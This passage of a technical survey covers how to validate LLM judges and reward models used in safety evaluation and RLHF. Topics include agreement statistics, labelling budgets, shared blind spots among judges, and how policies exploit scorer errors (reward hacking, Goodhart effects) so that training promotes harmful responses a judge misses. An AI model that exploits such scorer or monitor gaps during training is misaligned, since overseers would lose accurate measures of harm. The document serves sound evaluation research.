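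The judge should have the same information in this test as it will have in use. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, had three judges grade the same 54 responses with and without a note describing how a good response would behave. Mistral Small, the judge whose results changed most, identified 6 of the 7 policy-breaking responses with the note and only 3 without it. The sample is too small to say how much the note helps in general, but a judge that has such a note only during validation may do worse in use than its validation results suggest.

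At least two people should label each response independently. With only one labeller, the developer can't tell the judge's mistakes from the labeller's or measure how much people agree on the question. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of two human evaluators per study, but at least a quarter of the studies had none.

### Raw agreement when harm is rare

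When harm is rare, a judge can agree with most human labels by labeling every response "safe". In the running example, doing so would give 80% agreement on policy A and 90% on policy B, close to the actual judge's 84% and 89.5%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

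$p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the labeller each called responses harmful at their actual rates, but independently of each other. On policy A the judge flags 12% and the labeller 20%, so $p_e=0.12\times0.20+0.88\times0.80=0.728$ and kappa is 0.41. On policy B kappa is 0.38. A judge that labels every response safe has a kappa of zero on both policies.

Kappa still depends on how common harm is. With the same error rates, this judge's kappa would be 0.35 if half the responses were harmful and 0.11 if 1% were. A lower kappa on a safer policy therefore doesn't mean the judge has become worse.

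Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, doesn't have this problem. It is 0.675 for this judge at any rate of harm, and 0.5 for a judge that always gives the same answer. Doubling it and subtracting one gives the attenuation factor, 0.35, so balanced accuracy is the agreement statistic most directly related to how much a judge shrinks a difference.

When the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, the developer can also calculate the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. If a judge has a high AUROC but a low balanced accuracy, it ranks responses well but its threshold is in the wrong place, and moving the threshold would help. If both are low, moving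 the threshold probably wouldn't help.

Within-prompt pairwise accuracy, like the AUC reported earlier for judges of mathematics, makes this comparison only between responses to the same prompt. The restriction matters for training because GRPO also compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose that half of the prompts are dangerous, and that policy A responds harmfully to 38% of those and 2% of the others, or 20% overall. A scorer that gives every response to a dangerous prompt the same high harm score, and every other response the same low one, would have an AUROC of 0.78. Its within-prompt accuracy would be 0.5, no better than guessing, and a policy could learn nothing from its scores.

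| Statistic | Question | Judge with sensitivity 0.40, specificity 0.95 | Judge that always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often does the verdict match the label? | 84% on A, 89.5% on B | 80% on A, 90% on B |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance? | 0.41 on A, 0.38 on B | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | How well do the verdicts separate harmful from harmless? | 0.675 | 0.5 |
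| AUROC | Do harmful responses score higher across the whole pool? | 0.675 from verdicts alone | 0.5 |
| Within-prompt pairwise accuracy | Do they score higher than harmless responses to the same prompt? | 0.675 if errors are equally common on every prompt | 0.5 |

The last two figures don't show how many pairs are tied. Given one harmful and one harmless response, this judge orders them correctly 38% of the time, orders them incorrectly 3% of the time, and gives both the same verdict the other 59%. Some authors count ties as errors, which would make the pairwise accuracy 0.38, so anyone comparing published figures should check how ties were counted.

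Reynolds's study shows the base-rate problem in a real safety evaluation. The test items checked whether models can tell an instruction from other text, such as a quotation of an instruction on a web page. Three small models each answered 18 items, Reynolds labelled the 54 answers, and one of the three models then judged them all. On safety risk, the judge agreed with 72.2% of Reynolds's labels. Giving every answer the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The judge matched none of the 11 labels that recorded a risk. Kappa was 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.33.

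This case clearly shows what a raw agreement rate can conceal, but it is weak evidence about how good the judge was. All the labels are provisional and come from one person, who also wrote the items, and the 54 answers come from only 18 items. Even if the 11 answers were independent, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. The judge must also have given some of the 11 answers a label that was neither Reynolds's nor the most common one, perhaps a different level of risk, because otherwise kappa would have been negative. On the other hand, the judge had advantages it would not have in practice, since it saw the expected behaviour for each item and graded its own answers among the rest.

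A judge can gain agreement by ignoring a rare category. When Reynolds repeated the test with other judges, the best one on task success agreed with 77.8% of labels, while always giving the same answer would have agreed with 66.7%. That judge never used the label "partial success", which applied to 11 of the 54 answers. A table of the judge's verdicts against the human labels would show this, and it should accompany any single agreement figure.

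The table also shows the direction of the errors, which kappa does not. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help users get around unjust rules, the judge's kappa on harm was 0.557 with one reviewer and 0.495 with the other, not far above the 0.41 in the running example. But this judge found harm too often, and whenever it found none, the reviewers' consensus was also that there was none. It would therefore overstate the rate of harm, whereas the judge in the running example misses most of it.

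### A judge that ranks like a person but scores lower

A judge that scores on a scale can rank responses in the same order as people do and still score them higher or lower overall. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with rewards from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful plans. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how far each response encouraged the harmful behaviour or, on political topics, echoed the user's views. To check the judge, the three researchers rated 150 of the responses themselves, without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score.

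They held out one rater at a time and compared both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two. This shows whether the judge agrees with people as well as another person would, which is more informative than checking for perfect agreement. They measured agreement with Spearman's $\rho$ and Krippendorff's $\alpha$. Spearman's $\rho$ is a correlation between rankings and ignores the level of the scores. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ corrects for chance, as kappa does, and the version used here also gives larger disagreements a larger penalty.

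| Setting | Mean rating (1–5): people, judge | $\alpha$: held-out person, judge | $\rho$: held-out person, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 2.1, 1.7 | 0.723, 0.680 | 0.734, 0.755 |
| Advice on risky actions | 3.3, 2.5 | 0.796, 0.640 | 0.806, 0.849 |
| Political questions | nearly equal | 0.767, 0.844 | 0.764, 0.849 |
| All together | – | 0.807, 0.786 | 0.822, 0.831 |

In every setting, the judge ranked the responses at least as consistently as a person did, but in the two advice settings it rated them as less harmful than people did. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the judge can track changes in harm but that developers should not take its absolute scores at face value. It might therefore be adequate for checking whether policy A is worse than policy B, but not for checking whether average harm stays below a fixed limit.

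The argument assumes that the offset is constant and so cancels when one group's scores are subtracted from another's. The labels give little evidence on this, because the study's main measure compares responses to users who wanted encouragement with responses to users who did not, and 142 of the 150 labelled responses came from the first group. The offset was also larger in the setting where people saw more harm (0.8 points against 0.4). That could just be a difference between the settings, or the judge may understate serious harm more than mild harm, which would hide part of a real difference. Plotting the judge's scores against the human ratings within each setting would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the gap widens as harm increases. The sample also deliberately covered a wide range of the judge's scores, which tends to raise correlations above what a random sample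 would give.

### How many labels it takes

Sensitivity is usually the expensive quantity to estimate, because only harmful responses provide information about it. For a 95% margin of error $m$, the number of harmful responses needed is about

$$n_{\rm harmful}\approx \mathrm{Se}\,(1-\mathrm{Se})\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

Estimating a sensitivity of 0.40 with a margin of 10 percentage points takes 92 harmful responses. If 10% of responses are harmful, the developer has to label about 920 random responses to find that many. The developer would have to label about 460 for Policy A, where 20% are harmful, and 9,200 for a policy where 1% are. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples all of these numbers.

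Estimating specificity takes little extra labeling, because the 920 labels for policy B include about 830 harmless responses, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within 1.5 points. When harm is very rare, even that margin may be too wide, because false alarms can outnumber true detections. A 10-point margin on sensitivity leaves the attenuation factor anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.45. If the developer estimates sensitivity separately for two policies, the difference between the estimates has a margin of 14 points, so the check would miss moderate differences in the judge's sensitivity to the two policies' harmful responses.

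Labelling more of the responses that the judge's scores mark as suspicious can reduce the cost a good deal. Suppose policy B has written 10,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the judge produces a harm score before it applies its threshold. The developer sorts the responses into three groups and labels a different share of each:

| Group | Responses | Harmful | Labelled | Responses each label represents |
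|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 850 | 400 | 80 | 10.6 |
| Passed, score just below the threshold | 1,000 | 500 | 62 | 16.1 |
| Passed, low score | 8,150 | 100 | 112 | 72.8 |

These 254 labels give about as precise an estimate of the sensitivity as 920 random ones, but the developer has to weight each label by the number of responses it represents. Without the weights, the developer would estimate a sensitivity of about 0.54 and a specificity of about 0.77, when the true values are 0.40 and 0.95. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on psychological harm in chatbot conversations, oversampled rare positives in a similar way. It reports that a language model's labels matched a human annotator's on 92.4% of items, and states that this figure describes the targeted sample, not the whole population of responses.

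The low-scoring group needs more labels than it seems to, because it contains any harm that the judge misses completely. In the example, labeling 112 responses from that group would find one or two harmful ones on average. Finding none would give an estimated sensitivity of 0.44, and finding three would give 0.36. The saving also depends on the judge's scores being informative. If the missed harm were spread evenly over all the responses that the judge passed, even the best split would need more than 500 labels, nearly 80% of them for those responses.

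Pinterest has used this approach every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. If every item counted equally, the chance of selecting item $j$ would be

$$p_j\;\propto\;s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon$$

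where $s_j$ is a risk score from an existing safety model, and each selected item has a weight proportional to $1/p_j$. (The real system also favours items that more people saw.) The constant $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection, including items with very low scores. Without it, no weighting could recover what the risk score missed. A larger $\gamma$ finds more violations for the same number of labels but makes the weights more uneven, and in the company's simulations the trade-off worsened sharply once $\gamma$ exceeded 2.

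At Pinterest, a language model then labels the selected items, so the company also has to check that model. Dobi and colleagues estimate its error rates on subsamples from the same weighted design, because a convenience sample can give the wrong rates when errors are more common on risky content. They worry most about false alarms. If one item in a thousand breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, roughly half of its detections are mistakes.

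A small sample can also give a rate that looks perfect. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, and concentrated its human checks on reports to which the model gave a middling probability. The checks found no false positives, so the estimated specificity was exactly 1. The study treated this value as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to its final estimates.

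### The limit set by human disagreement

All these calculations assume that the human labels are right. In Dai and colleagues' data, crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% of the time on safety. When labellers had to combine the two into one overall preference, agreement was only 61.65%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, found that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

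A scorer can't agree with such labels much more often than people do. If each question has two possible answers, one of them right, and labellers err independently and equally often, an agreement rate of 66.53% means that each labeller is right about 79% of the time. A perfect scorer would then agree with a single labeller on 79% of the questions, and with the majority of three labellers on 88%. A developer might spend months trying to improve a scorer that had already reached 79%, even though the remaining disagreements were all due to errors in the labels.

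Label errors distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when harm is rare. Suppose a careful labeller recognizes 90% of harmful responses and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones as harmful. In 1,000 of policy B's responses, this person would mark 90 harmful responses and 45 harmless ones. A perfect judge would flag only 90 of those 135, so its sensitivity would appear to be 0.67. The judge in the running example would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.28 instead of 0.40.

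The second labeller makes this visible. Two people with these error rates would agree on about 90% of the 1,000 responses and disagree on about 104, but their kappa would be only 0.56. If a third person settled the disagreements correctly, which would require 104 extra labels, only about three responses would still have the wrong label. In practice, the gain would be smaller because some responses mislead everyone, so labellers' mistakes are not independent.

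Research on language testing gives an unusually detailed picture of how unreliable one rater can be. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed ratings of 140 recordings, mostly of people speaking English as a second language, by about 80 trained raters. Two raters' fluency scores had an average correlation of only 0.393. The reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in that rater's scores that reflects real differences between speakers, was $r_1=0.371$. The average of $k$ raters has reliability

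$$r_k=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

and even a perfect scorer can't be expected to correlate with that average above $\sqrt{r_k}$. The limit is 0.61 for one rater, 0.74 for two, 0.86 for five and 0.99 for all 80.

Uehara's automatic scorer had a correlation of 0.818 with the average of all the raters, compared with about 0.62 for an individual rater, and it did better than 81% of them. Tested against one rater's scores, the same scorer would have had a correlation of only about 0.5. It rated speech fluency, and people may agree more readily about dangerous instructions than about hesitant speech, but noise in one rater's scores lowers the measured correlation for any kind of rating. Being "as good as a human" is also a low standard where individual people agree poorly. Averaging different people's ratings tends to cancel their random errors, but a judge that favours one style makes the same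 error on every response in that style.

Better instructions can raise the limit. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety labels, at first had crowdworkers assess safety and rank responses in one pass. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, and the paper attributes much of the increase to splitting the work into two stages.

Labellers sometimes disagree because they interpret the labelling question differently. One model in Reynolds's study refused to reveal a secret code but repeated the code while explaining its refusal. Two competent labellers could give this response different verdicts, and adding more labellers would only show which interpretation is more popular. Reynolds recommends finding out why labellers disagree before settling on a label, and leaving the response marked as ambiguous if the criteria conflict. A developer comparing policies could then report the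 result with and without the ambiguous responses.

### Why a second judge cannot replace people

Because human labels are slow and noisy, researchers may be tempted to check one judge against another. Two judges often agree with each other more than people do. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to talk with dementia patients and had two judges from different developers check 2,000 simulated conversations for safety violations. The judges disagreed on only 47 conversations, with a kappa of 0.87. The study's human annotators did a different task, choosing the better of two responses, and had a kappa of 0.52 with one another.

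High agreement between two judges shows that they apply a similar standard, but that standard may be wrong. A kappa of 0.87 with 47 disagreements implies that each judge flagged about 10% of the conversations. The study's main evaluator, a third judge, reported violations in 2.1% of the same policy's test conversations. The conversations and instructions may have differed, so this gap doesn't prove that any judge was wrong, but the agreement between the first two doesn't establish the true rate. Song and colleagues inspected the 47 disagreements by hand, which can't reveal violations that both judges missed.

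Such shared misses can be common. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check whether other models' outputs were valid. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs, and only 2% were caught by every model. If each model had independently missed half of the invalid outputs, only about one in 16,000 would have been missed by all 14. Language models learn from similar data and may well share blind spots, so adding judges gives much less protection than it would if their errors were independent. For example, two judges that can't recognize subtle harm would agree on every subtly harmful response, and both would be wrong.

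Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. Eshuijs and colleagues compared the judge that supplied their training reward with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found a rank correlation of only 0.572, compared with 0.830 for the harm scores. The low correlation is a reason to examine the reward judge more closely, though it doesn't show which model was wrong.

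*Damage Predicts Recovery* used a second judge to help choose which responses a human would label. The two judges agreed on 91.6% of 3,000 responses, and a human labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements. The paper reports that the main judge matched the human on 91.4% of responses, after weighting the two groups by their real frequency. The human sided with the main judge in three out of five disagreements. These figures imply that the human also rejected about 6% of the verdicts on which the judges agreed. Because agreements were much more common, they contained roughly 60% of the main judge's errors, and a developer who had labelled only the disagreements would have missed all of those errors.

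## How well checks before training predict its result

Checks before training take far less compute than training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran their benchmark on an average reward model with 8 billion parameters in about eight minutes, while each of their training runs took two days on 16 GPUs. To test whether a check predicts the result of training, researchers have to train a separate policy with every scorer they compare. This takes so much compute that the available correlations come from small numbers of scorers.

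### Accuracy as a predictor

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, made an early attempt to test how well checks on a reward model predict human votes on the policy trained with it. They built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 human choices between responses and from questions with checkable answers. They then trained one policy for each of nine popular reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the "chosen" one, and a response of random rank became the "rejected" one. They trained Llama on each reward model's pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones and needs no reward model during training. Visitors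 to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and a few unmodified models.

Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the policies' ratings. Accuracy on the human choices was the best predictor. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall was almost uncorrelated with the ratings, and scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, were negatively correlated with them.

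With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and prompt type with the same nine ratings, so some would correlate well by chance. A correlation can also depend heavily on a single reward model. In the published figures, average accuracy on the questions with checkable answers correlates with the ratings at about 0.60, but at only 0.33 without the most accurate reward model, Athene-RM-70B. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 was more accurate than the 7-billion one (63% against 60%), yet the policy trained with it was rated 31 points lower, well outside the margins of error. Likewise, the policy trained with Xie and colleagues' most accurate probe was their weakest.

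The experiment can't show whether low reward variance does any harm, because DPO used only the order of the scores. Compressing a reward model's scores into a narrower range without creating ties would have produced the same training pairs. All the responses also came from the starting policy, so the reward models never scored responses from the policy after DPO had changed it.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model in place of human preferences so that they could calculate the outcome directly. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, each with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Any of the ten can serve as the truth while another serves as the imperfect scorer, which gives 90 combinations. For each, they calculated the share of the possible gain that the policy kept:

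$$\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J^*$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the scorer, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the true reward with the same settings. The missing share measures regret, the gain a developer loses by optimising against an imperfect scorer.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for training with PPO. The 90 combinations share ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent combinations would. The set-up also probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it would be in practice, because these reward models differ only in how much random noise their labels contained, while real ones also differ in what they systematically overrate. Even in this set-up, reward models of similar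 accuracy led to policies with quite different regret.

Wen and colleagues also tried taking the responses in the test pairs from the policy they would later optimise, which gave no consistent improvement. The rank correlation with the PPO result was 0.65, against 0.61 with RewardBench's own responses, but for best-of-n it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. This is some evidence that on-policy responses are not essential, though the errors here came from random label noise, the kind least likely to depend on who wrote the text. Razin and colleagues warn, however, that accuracy on an existing benchmark may mislead when its responses differ substantially from the policy's own.

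The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted the result best when the better response in each test pair came from near the top of the quality range and the worse one from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy into the high-scoring region, so the scorer has to be accurate there. A saturated scorer is weakest in that region.

### A plateau among decent reward models

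Malik and colleagues ran the larger experiment. In most of their benchmark's six domains, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged each policy's results on nine standard tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses by the starting policy, without training the policy.

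| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones, matched to the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three poor ones, matched to the policy | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Five mismatched ones | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 | 49.2–56.4 |

Across the 12 matched reward models, the benchmark score correlates at about 0.9 with the PPO result. Among the nine decent ones, the correlation is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few policies. The benchmark can identify a reward model that would ruin a policy, but it didn't help choose among the rest.

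Three of the mismatched reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a model from the Tulu family, and the other two were trained only on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Among these five, the higher a reward model's benchmark score, the worse its PPO result. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 trained a policy that scored 54.5, hardly better than no training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues tried another KL penalty. They found a similar pattern on other accuracy benchmarks, but the experiment doesn't establish why a mismatch is so damaging. The result is consistent with Razin and colleagues' proof that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

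The nine policies on the plateau may be equally good, because the differences between their scores look like chance. Two of the nine reward models have nominally identical recipes, with the same base model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That gap is two thirds of the range across all nine. The measure can still detect some differences, since it separates all nine policies from the mismatched ones by between 1 and 6 points.

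However, each policy's score comes from its best intermediate checkpoint across several settings, and picking the best result tends to narrow the differences between policies' scores. Averaging over nine tasks can also hide a gain on one task and a loss on another. The best-of-16 results show that the nine reward models differ in how well they choose between responses, although one weak model accounts for about half the range in those results.

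The plateau is therefore fairly good evidence that the policies learned the skills in the nine tasks about equally well from these reward models, to within about a point. Shared training data would be enough to explain this, since all nine reward models were trained at least partly on the same mixture of preferences, and a policy trained directly on that mixture with DPO scored 60.3. The plateau is much weaker evidence that people would find the nine policies equally good, because people didn't judge them. Repeated runs with each reward model and a blind human comparison of the resulting policies would settle the matter, but each run takes two days on 16 GPUs.

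### Ties against judgement quality

Accuracy benchmarks don't measure how often a judge gives responses the same score, and GRPO can't learn from those ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, recorded both accuracy and ties for judges that check rubric criteria. They used GRPO to train two small Qwen policies in medicine and in science with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, for eight combinations of policy, field and judge. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained policies on two test sets per combination, for 16 comparisons.

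In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or graded it from 0 to 10. Grades reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations. With GPT-OSS-20B, the policies trained on grades did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though its grades agreed with the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. With the smaller judge, the policies trained on grades did better in only three of eight, although grades reduced ties there too. This may be because a capable judge replaces ties with real distinctions while a weak one guesses, as Girrbach and colleagues' experiment with finer scales suggests.

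The other experiment changed when the judge wrote its critique. Policies did best in 12 of the 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. That order also gave the most accurate verdicts in five of the eight combinations, while no order consistently reduced ties. Accuracy therefore indicated the better judge in this experiment and ties did not, the reverse of what happened with grades and GPT-OSS-20B.

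The differences between policies are small. With GPT-OSS-20B, grades raised the average score by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the standard deviations between repeated runs were mostly between 0.003 and 0.014. If grades made no difference, scores with grades would still be higher in at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons 23% of the time. The 16 comparisons here aren't independent, because each trained policy was evaluated on two tests. Zhang and colleagues took their reference labels from a majority vote of three language models, one of which also scored the policies.

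| Study | Training method | Scorers | Outcome measure | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | RLOO | 6 | Gain in ground-truth reward | 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 for the benchmark |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | Share of the possible gain | 0.64 for accuracy |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 12 matched | Average of nine tasks | About 0.9 for all 12, −0.26 for the best nine |
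| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO | 2 judges, several formats | Rubric score from a larger model | None reported, only counts of wins |

A correlation depends heavily on how much the scorers differ. Malik and colleagues' correlation of 0.9 is high mostly because they included poor reward models, some of which had learned from deliberately reversed preferences. For a developer choosing among several reasonable scorers, the correlation among the best nine models is more relevant.

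### Forecasting the effect of a changed reward model

A developer often has a narrower question than which scorer is best. There is already a policy in training, someone proposes a change to its reward model, and the developer wants to know what the policy will do differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, answer this with a short calculation:

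1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a set of prompts from the current policy.
2. Score every response with the old and the new reward model, and subtract to get the change in reward, $\Delta r$. (For GRPO, first divide each model's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt.)
3. Measure the behaviour of interest, $f$, in every response, such as its length or whether it is a refusal.
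4. Calculate the covariance of $f$ and $\Delta r$ within each prompt, and average over prompts.
5. Multiply by a constant $\kappa$, estimated from earlier runs, to get the predicted change in the behaviour:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big]$$

For example, suppose four responses to a prompt have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the new reward model changes their scores by 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The covariance between length and score change is 12.5. Because it is positive, the formula predicts that training with the new reward model will produce longer responses than training with the old one. The formula works because each small step of training multiplies a response's probability by roughly $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is the response's reward. To first order, this changes the average of a property $f$, such as length,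 by $\eta$ times its covariance with the reward.

The same reasoning connects the two checks that the earlier experiments treated as rivals. If $f$ is the true quality $q$ of a response, the early gain in quality for a prompt is about

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)=\eta\,\rho\,\sigma_q\,\sigma_r$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of quality and score among the policy's responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. Reward variance is $\sigma_r^2$, while accuracy mainly reflects $\rho$. A scorer needs both, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that an average of variance and accuracy predicted better than either alone. GRPO divides by $\sigma_r$ and leaves only $\rho\,\sigma_q$.

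To test the forecast, Wang and colleagues made eight altered copies of a reward model, each placing a higher or lower value on headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. After finalizing their forecasts, they trained each of six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on every copy and on an unaltered control, for a total of 54 runs. They excluded two of the copies, under which responses grew uncontrollably long, by a rule set in advance. For the other six copies, 20 of the 24 forecasts had a consistent sign across the six policies, and all 20 were right.

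The forecast explained 82% of the squared change in headers, lists and length, so its typical error was about 42% of the typical change. But that figure uses $\kappa$ values fitted to the same runs. A fairer test kept $\kappa$ fixed and replaced the reward model with three better ones that Wang and colleagues hadn't altered. The forecast then explained 66%, with a typical error of about 58% of the typical change, and correctly predicted the direction of all seven consistent changes. With GRPO, it explained 75%.

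Forecasts of quality stayed accurate for much less time. Wang and colleagues used two stronger reward models as the standard and forecast how much each change would widen the gap between the training reward and that standard. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six copies almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. With only six copies, −0.77 could be due to chance, but the ranking also reversed in a replication and under GRPO. The three better reward models kept their order throughout.

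### When training leaves the tested responses behind

The reversal is an example of the main objection to any check done before training, which is that training moves the policy to responses the check didn't cover. Theorists call the resulting problem error-regret mismatch. A scorer can have a tiny average error on the responses used to test it, and training with it can still produce a policy with large regret.

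Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses to each prompt is harmful, and that the scorer gives these responses 1 when they are worth 0. All the others are worth about 0.5, and the scorer scores them correctly. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain one response of each kind, so the scorer's accuracy is 99.8%. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. But with $\lambda=0.05$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective raises the odds of a harmful response by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.05}$, or about 22,000, so 96% of its responses would be harmful.

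Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a general bound on this kind of loss. Let $w$ be the factor by which optimisation multiplies a response's probability, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the starting responses. Then

$$\big|\text{gain in score}-\text{gain in true quality}\big|\;\le\;\sigma_e\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(w-1)^2\big]}$$

The square root measures how far the policy has moved, and is zero if the policy hasn't changed. In the example $\sigma_e$ is only 0.03, but the square root is about 30, so the score can overstate the true gain by up to 0.96. The overstatement reaches that limit here because the errors fall on the responses that training promotes. No tighter bound is possible if you know only the size of the error.

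Bakshi and Bose also measured the problem in simulated robots. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, proposes 256 variations on its plan, scores them with a model trained on preference labels, and executes an average weighted towards the high scores. Harder search gives more weight to the best-scoring plans. In a drawer-opening task, a scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but across the planner's own proposals its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. With hard search, the robot failed to open the drawer in 9 of 20 runs, although the imitating policy opened it every time.

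A scorer trained on 300 human labels had the highest held-out accuracy of any scorer, 97%, but the planner never opened the drawer in 20 runs when it searched hard using that scorer. The accuracy figure excluded pairs that were too close for the labeller to decide. There were 55 of these among the 300 pairs, and experiments with the same pairs suggest that the planner needed to know which option in each was better. Elsewhere, held-out results underestimated the scorer. For a hopping robot, the scorer's correlation with the true reward was 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 across the planner's proposals.

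These experiments use small networks, and the planner searches for actions without updating a policy's weights, so the numbers don't apply to language models. The paper is a preprint, and Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used an AI system for the code and derivations, which they reviewed. The bound takes one line to prove and holds for any scorer. The results are best read as a clear demonstration that held-out accuracy can miss a problem, not as an estimate of how often that happens.

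### What best-of-n selection can add

Best-of-n selection is the easiest way to put some optimisation pressure on a scorer. The scorer's picks are judged by people or checked against a known answer to see whether they are better than the average response. Unlike accuracy on random pairs, this tests the scorer on the responses it rates highest. If the scores and true quality are jointly normal, the result can be predicted from accuracy on random pairs. A scorer that orders a share $c$ of pairs correctly has a correlation of $\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$ with quality, and best-of-n achieves a fraction of the gain from perfect selection equal to that correlation. For $c=0.75$, this is 71%. A much worse result would mean that the scorer's errors are concentrated among its top scores.

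A bad result is therefore a useful warning. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, picking the best of 16 actions with a scorer trained on 500 labels gave a lower return than taking a single action at random (530 versus 755). With 2,000 labels, selection beat the single action at every $n$ they tried.

A good result is less informative, because selection can only pick from the $n$ responses sampled. In the example with one overrated response in 1,000, best-of-16 would return a harmful response for only 1.6% of prompts, and a developer who looked at 20 picks would probably see none. Selection also depends only on the order of the scores, so unless scores tie, it can't show that they are too close together for RLOO to learn quickly.

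Best-of-n has a mixed record as a stand-in for training. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, so best-of-16 added little to what benchmark accuracy already showed. Among their nine decent reward models, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results was about −0.1. Among the five mismatched ones, best-of-16 and PPO produced exactly opposite rankings.

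The test also needs a policy whose responses vary in quality. Malik and colleagues first tried generating the responses with stronger models, but too many of the 16 were correct for the choice to matter.

### What checks during training can add

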